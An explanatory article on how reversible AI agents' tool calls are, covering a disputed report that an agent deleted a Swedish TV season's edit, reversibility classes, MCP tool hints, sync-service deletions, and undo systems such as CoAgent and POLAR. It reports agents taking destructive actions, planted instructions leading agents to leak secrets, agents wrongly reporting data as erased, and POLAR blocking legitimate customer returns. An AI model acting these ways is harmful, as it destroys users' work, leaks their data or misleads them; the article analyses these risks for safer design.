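In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition. The newspaper's sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server. The season was due to start on 22 November, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*, but the broadcaster TV4 postponed it to 2027.

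TV4 disputes the cause. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that the programme director ruled out an agent acting independently but also said it wasn't clear what had happened. According to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026), TV4 later concluded from its investigation that human error was the cause and no AI was involved. TV4 hasn't published the details of that investigation, and Aftonbladet's sources are anonymous, so this is at most a disputed case of damage by an agent.

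None of the accounts gives the number of files or gigabytes lost. Aftonbladet reported the loss as several hundred days of work that would take several hundred people to redo. The raw footage survived, so the editors could start again. Video editing programs often store an edit as a small project file that refers to the footage. If Mastiff's edit was stored this way, a limit based on gigabytes would have protected the much larger footage but could have missed the edit.

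TV4 acknowledges that the backup failed, which would have turned a deletion by either a person or an agent into months of delay. The accounts contain no explanation of how it failed. Tom's Hardware points out that RAID, a common way for servers to spread data over several disks, protects against a broken disk but not against a deletion, which takes effect on all of them. Snapshots or a version history might still have held the edit. Even a nightly backup can be incomplete or unreadable, so it is safest to test it by restoring a few files before an agent gets write access, while the originals still exist.

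## What happens when the effect cannot be undone?

Supporters of a trash default argue that an agent needn't ask before doing something the user can reverse. Few people object, but the principle covers less of an agent's work than it seems to. Restoring a file exactly can still erase what a colleague has written in it since the agent changed it, and it doesn't help if the agent has already emailed the file to the wrong client.

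### Five classes of tool call

In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi proposed Reversibility Classes, which sort tool calls by what recovery would take if each call did exactly what the agent requested. They also suggested a policy for each class. The examples below apply their definitions to everyday work.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Act without asking | List a folder |
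| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Act, then tell the user | Edit a private file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A further action, at a known and limited cost, that leads to an acceptable state | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance | Create a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Remove a colleague's access to a folder |
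| R4, irreversible | Nothing can take back the effect or make up for it | Never act alone, though a person can authorise the action | Email a file to a client |

Only in the restorable class may an agent change something first and tell the user afterwards. A call has to meet three conditions to belong there:

- A version history or a copy made before the call contains the complete earlier state.
- The user or agent can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
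- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A trash folder usually meets all three conditions for private files, but may not for shared ones. Suppose an agent trashes the current price list, and a salesperson who can't find it quotes last year's prices to a customer. Restoring the list takes a few seconds but doesn't withdraw the quote.

Davidov could recover the photos he nearly lost because iCloud had kept them, but neither he nor Claude knew that when the script ran. Waghmare and Sufi's policy would have counted the deletion as irreversible, because it requires the system to confirm that a saved copy exists before the call.

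The software looks up each call in a registry of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. It treats unknown tools as irreversible and classifies a call with several effects by the worst one. By default, it asks for approval for calls classed as compensable or worse and leaves the rest to the harness's existing permissions. Of the 203 registered tools that change anything, 31 (15%) are classed as restorable and 115 (57%) as irreversible. The servers include outside services such as Stripe, which handles payments, so the shares for file tools alone could be quite different.

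Researchers disagree about how to classify some actions. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) use a similar four-class scheme but list a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. A correction is enough if the email gave the wrong meeting time, but not if it had a salary list attached. Waghmare and Sufi's stricter rule is the better default for an unattended agent because a harness can't easily tell these two emails apart.

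### Restoring over later work

In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring a whole saved copy erased later work in all eight cases where someone had edited the file after the agent, whereas a merge never did. The test texts were nearly identical, so these counts don't show how often people lose work this way. But the risk grows with time, since a colleague is more likely to have edited a file after a week than after a minute. It is also higher for overwritten files than for deleted ones, because people don't normally edit a file in the trash but keep working in an overwritten one without knowing that anything is missing.

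Waghmare and Sufi also tested undo in Git. Their registry lists a commit as restorable because a soft reset can move the branch back by one commit without changing the files. This worked after an ordinary commit. When the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, the reset restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. Without that record, the next commit would look like ordinary work in the project's history. When a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, the reset removed the colleague's commit from the branch and kept the agent's, because the command goes back one step from the latest commit.

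In a test with the database program SQLite, an agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a check for successful restoration would have passed even though the other person's row was gone. A check on an undo therefore needs to confirm both that the agent's mistake is gone and that later work is still there.

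*DART* (2026) similarly distinguishes a rollback that is mechanically possible from one that is still valid given what has happened since. For example, if an agent renames a report and a colleague sends customers a link to the new name, renaming it back breaks the link, and comparing the file's contents would not reveal the problem.

### No fewer prompts

An agent that sorts calls by reversibility could in theory ask users fewer questions by making restorable changes without confirmation. Waghmare and Sufi also used their replay of 2,158 recorded runs to compare their own rule for when to ask, the reversibility guard, with simpler rules. In 29 of the runs where an attacker had planted instructions, the attack succeeded and the researchers could identify the harmful action.

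| Rule | Approval requests in 1,209 ordinary runs | Harmful actions it would have paused, of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about severe actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask before every write | 1,895 | 18 |
| Reversibility guard | 1,904 | 29 |
| Reversibility guard, with web visits as ordinary reads | 1,891 | 18 |

The guard produced nine more confirmation prompts than the simple rule about writes, so the classes did not reduce the burden on users. Each rule would have produced about 1.6 prompts per run.

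The guard paused 11 more harmful actions, but all 11 pauses depend on the assumption that an agent can leak data just by requesting a web page, for instance by putting a password in the address. If web visits count as ordinary reads, the advantage disappears. The assumption is sound, but a much simpler guard could use the same rule. The replay also can't show what the agent or the user would have done after a pause.

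### How reliable the classes are

Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that their labels are weak. They drafted the registry with AI assistance, and the only completed review was Sufi's, also done with AI help. Sufi rated 148 of the 150 tools reviewed. For 139 of them, Sufi approved, in batches, ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were stricter.

The registry and the review differed most on restorable tools, the class that matters most for a trash default. Of the 31 tools that the registry lists as restorable, the review kept one in that class and moved the other 30 to stricter classes. Some of this difference comes from different assumptions about who might notice a change or carry out the recovery. Even so, a user should hesitate to let an agent act without asking just because a tool is labelled restorable, since the proposal's own co-author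 usually changed that label on review.

The software passed all 738 checks of its rules, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so passing them only confirms that the program follows its rules. Waghmare and Sufi don't claim that the system reduces harm in practice.

A tool is classed by its broadest effect unless a rule covers a narrower use, so a coding agent's tool for running any shell command would presumably count as irreversible. The user would have to write many of these rules or approve almost every command.

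### What tool hints leave out

MCP already lets a server's developer describe each tool with four yes-or-no hints. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the standard's own blog, they cover whether the tool only reads, whether it can make destructive changes or only add things, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. If the developer leaves the hints out, the tool is treated by default as one that can make destructive changes, is unsafe to call twice and reaches outside systems.

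None of the four hints covers whether a change can be undone. A tool that moves a file to the trash and one that permanently erases it could have identical hints. Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their own classes as well as they could and compared the results with their registry for 481 tools. The classes differed for 118 tools (24.5%), with the hints giving a stricter class for 85 and a more lenient one for 33. All 13 compensable tools in the comparison differed, because no combination of hints corresponds to that class.

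Many of these differences wouldn't affect the user, but 61 would change whether the harness asks for approval. If it followed the hints, it would ask about 41 tools that don't need approval according to the registry, and wouldn't ask about 20 that do. Ten of those 20 had a read-only hint although the registry lists them as irreversible. Given the doubts about the registry, these cases are worth investigating but aren't proven errors in the hints.

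A server's hint can also be false. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 version of the standard, therefore requires programs to distrust hints from servers they don't trust. A harness can safely use a hint from an untrusted server to add a confirmation prompt, but not to skip one.

MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026) reports a proposal for a fifth hint, `reversibleHint`, along with hints for tools that read private data or can send data out. `reversibleHint` would help a harness distinguish moving a file to the trash from deleting it permanently. But a single yes or no can't show that a Git commit is easy to undo except during a merge, or that a trashed file is recoverable for only 30 days. The server's developer also can't know whether the user's disk has snapshots.

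Even closing a browser tab can be reversible in some circumstances but not others. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a plain form, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's restore command. The text came back in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. In a form with a rich-text editor, the text was lost in all three browsers.

### Secrets that leave the computer

Reading a password doesn't change the file, so a dry run would report no changes and nothing would go to the trash. The damage occurs if the agent then sends the password somewhere. Waghmare and Sufi's guard therefore looks at the whole session. Once an agent has read data, the guard treats any later call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the user has approved the destination in advance.

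This rule is hard to apply to a shell, where almost any command could open a network connection. Model Context Protocol warns that a single injected instruction could make any agent with unrestrained shell access leak data. Blocking network access for ordinary commands and requiring approval for specific addresses is more dependable than trying to recognize every command that might send something.

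A preview is still useful if it covers the sending step. The Model Context Protocol recommends showing the user a tool's inputs before the call reaches the server, partly to prevent accidental leaks. For an upload, the confirmation prompt should show the destination and the contents, because a user might approve `report.zip` without knowing that the agent included the `.env` file in it.

After a leak, the user can replace a stolen password or key so that the old one no longer works. This usually limits the damage, though someone has to notice the leak first. A customer's medical history can't be replaced, and a competitor who has read a business plan will still know what it says.

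### Deletions that spread through sync services

In a synced folder, a deletion reaches every copy. Ask Leo!'s *Deleted Files Are Removed Everywhere* explains that when a user deletes a file on one computer, OneDrive, Microsoft's cloud storage service, removes it from the cloud. The OneDrive program on a second computer then detects the removal and deletes its own copy. *How to Recover Deleted Files from iCloud Drive on iPhone and iPad*, a user-written guide on Apple's forum, warns that iCloud Drive is also a syncing service, not a traditional backup.

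The cloud service usually has its own trash. For personal accounts, Microsoft keeps deleted files for 30 days, or less if the bin fills up. The University of Bath keeps files deleted by its staff and students for up to 93 days, according to *Changes that have been made*.

Users may not know which trash to look in. Microsoft's *MC1269861*, a notice to administrators about a 2026 change, explains that files deleted from the cloud no longer appear in a computer's own Recycle Bin or Trash, while files deleted on that computer still do. If an agent on a desktop PC moves a synced contract to the Recycle Bin and the owner looks for it on a laptop, the laptop's bin probably won't contain it. The contract is in the desktop's bin and in OneDrive's bin on the web. If the agent had instead used a command that skips the Recycle Bin, only the web copy would be left.

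A wrapper can recognize a synced folder from its path and include both places in its message. It should also be especially careful with overwrites there, because the sync service will copy the new contents to every device.

OneDrive asks for confirmation before a very large deletion. *OneDrive asks to "Delete these 13888 items?"*, a page on Microsoft's Learn site, discusses a case where choosing to keep the items normally restores the earlier state, while confirming removes them from the cloud and all synced devices. This prompt doesn't depend on the agent harness, so it can appear even if a script deleted the files, but it wouldn't appear if only the single contract were deleted.

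### Scripts that change more than files

Suppose a small firm asks an agent to archive last year's invoices. The agent writes a script that moves 300 PDF files into an `archive` folder, records each file's new location in the firm's database and emails the accountant a list. The owner then realises the accountant still needed the files in the old folder. Moving them back takes a moment, but afterwards the database points to 300 missing files and the email is wrong.

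Restoring the agent to an earlier checkpoint can make matters worse. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that a checkpoint can't undo actions on outside services, and that the restored agent may repeat them. Here, it could send the accountant a second email.

Undoing the database update means recording each old value beforehand and checking for later changes. For one invoice, the undo could be:

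```
UPDATE invoices SET folder = '2025'
WHERE id = 118 AND folder = 'archive';
```

The last condition prevents the undo from overwriting a newer value. If a colleague has since moved invoice 118 to `disputed`, the command matches no rows and changes nothing. Waghmare and Sufi tested such an update in SQLite. It restored the old value if nobody had changed the row in the meantime, and otherwise kept the newer one.

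Few agent systems offer a way to roll back changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found one in only 27 of 435 works. Many of the 435 had other aims, so the low count reflects how little attention researchers have given the problem more than how hard it is.

### Saving what the undo will need

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds an undo into the tools themselves so that several agents can change the same live system at once. It gives the agents a fixed order at the start. If their changes take effect in the wrong order, it undoes them and applies them again in the right one, so it needs a way to reverse almost every change.

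Each tool has three parts. `prepare` runs first and saves everything needed for the undo. `exec` makes the change. `reverse` is a script that can restore the earlier state. For a tool that deletes a database, `prepare` saves its structure and all its rows, because they couldn't be reconstructed afterwards. A tool for the invoice job could save the old paths and database values in the same way.

Tools that send external mail or make payments cannot have a `reverse`, so CoAgent tags them as unrecoverable. It refuses such a call until every agent earlier in the order has finished, then notifies the waiting agent that it can go ahead. By then, no earlier agent can change the information an email was based on. This prevents conflicts between agents, but no person checks the message, so an email with the wrong address would still go out.

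The results are promising but narrow. In ten pairs of conflicting tasks, agents using CoAgent worked 1.4 times as fast as agents taking turns, and their results were correct nearly as often. In a separate test, one agent worked through 71 maintenance tasks on a Kubernetes cluster, a system that runs software across many machines, while a second agent built the tools. The second agent built 12 tools that made changes, and all 12 had a working `reverse` script. The first agent completed 63 tasks with the tools and 45 with an ordinary shell. Lyu and colleagues attribute that gain to the tools' guidance on what to check, not to the ability to undo changes.

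A script can run successfully without restoring everything, as the Git tests showed. CoAgent also deletes the saved data when the session commits, so a user who finds a mistake the next day can't use that data. A version for personal files would need to keep it for a set period, as a trash folder does.

### Searching for an inverse action

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) checks whether an undo exists before the agent acts. For each tool, a person writes down whether another tool can reverse its effect, under what condition and with what loss. They also give each entry a weight *w* between 0 and 1 to show their confidence in it. When an agent is about to change something, POLAR searches these entries for a sequence of undo steps and scores each step.

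| Entry for the tool | Score of the undo step |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses it | *w* |
| It is reversible while a condition holds | *w* if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for it | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| It uses something up for good or affects the outside world | 0 |

The sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.80. Suppose the agent is about to book a flight and could compensate by cancelling it later for a small fee. With a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, the score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855, so the booking goes ahead. With a loss of 0.20, the score falls to 0.76 and POLAR blocks the booking.

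The researchers tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, using six fairly small models and 150 runs for each combination of model and business. It improved the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations. Four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on the airline tasks. The two most capable models lost points in five of their six combinations. For instance, GPT-OSS-120B's score on the shop tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

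In the shop tasks, POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers can legitimately request. Because a user may want an irreversible action, asking about it makes more sense than refusing. POLAR has an option to ask, but Kang and colleagues withheld comparative results for that option because the records were incomplete.

POLAR's search for undo sequences may have helped only by making the agent more cautious. In one test, the researchers removed most of the undo entries for the airline tasks, so POLAR refused nearly every change. The model still gained 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 with the full set. POLAR also never ran the undo sequences it found. For files, a wrapper can do better by confirming that a saved copy exists and can be read.

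### When the data must really go

Sometimes the user wants a deletion to be permanent. A customer may ask a firm to delete their personal data, or an employee may have to clear a laptop before returning it. A wrapper that moves files to the trash instead of deleting them leaves these jobs unfinished, and an agent that doesn't know about the wrapper may wrongly report that the data is gone.

A user with more safeguards has more copies of a deleted file to find. If an agent deletes `customers.csv` from an iCloud Drive folder on a Mac, copies may remain in the local trash, in iCloud, in a filesystem snapshot, in the harness's checkpoints and in a backup. CoAgent's `prepare` step could add another. Apple's *Permanently remove deleted files on iCloud.com* describes how to remove a recently deleted file permanently by deleting it again on the website. After that, Apple offers no way to recover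 it.

A safe erasure tool would remove named items, so that it doesn't also destroy whatever else is in the trash. It would search for the other copies, ask a person once and report any it couldn't reach:

```
Erased:      customers.csv from the local trash
Still kept:  iCloud Recently Deleted, until 3 January 2027
             Time Machine backup of 1 December 2026
```

Under Waghmare and Sufi's policy, an agent could erase the file only with the user's authorisation. To save time, a harness could combine the approvals for deletion and erasure in one prompt, as long as the prompt makes clear that no copy will be left.

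### Using the three safeguards together

Each of the usual safeguards can still do part of the job when an effect is hard or impossible to undo.

| Situation | Dry run | Trash or saved copy | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is about to send a file | Can show the contents and recipient | Can't recall the file | Can stop the sending |
| A deletion will spread through a sync service | Can warn that the folder is synced | Works until the last bin erases the file | Can stop the deletion |
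| A script changes files and a database | Can list the file changes, but needs a test database for the rest | Restores the files, but not the database | Can stop the script if the prompt covers both |
| The data must be erased | Can list the remaining copies | Keeps what the user wants gone | Can catch a wrong file before it is too late |

Only confirmation can stop a mistaken action in every row of the table. But people often approve dangerous commands out of habit, so a harness should save confirmation for effects that dry runs and trash can't handle. Changing the tools can make such effects rarer. Zhai and colleagues argue that a workflow can postpone its irreversible steps, since even a better planner can't unsend a delivered email. An email tool could save a draft or hold each message for ten minutes, and a payment tool could schedule the transfer for the next day.

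In the invoice job, the agent could save the old paths and values, move the files and update the database, then show the owner the result and the unsent email. The owner would have only one question to answer, and could spot the mistake about the old folder while everything could still be undone.
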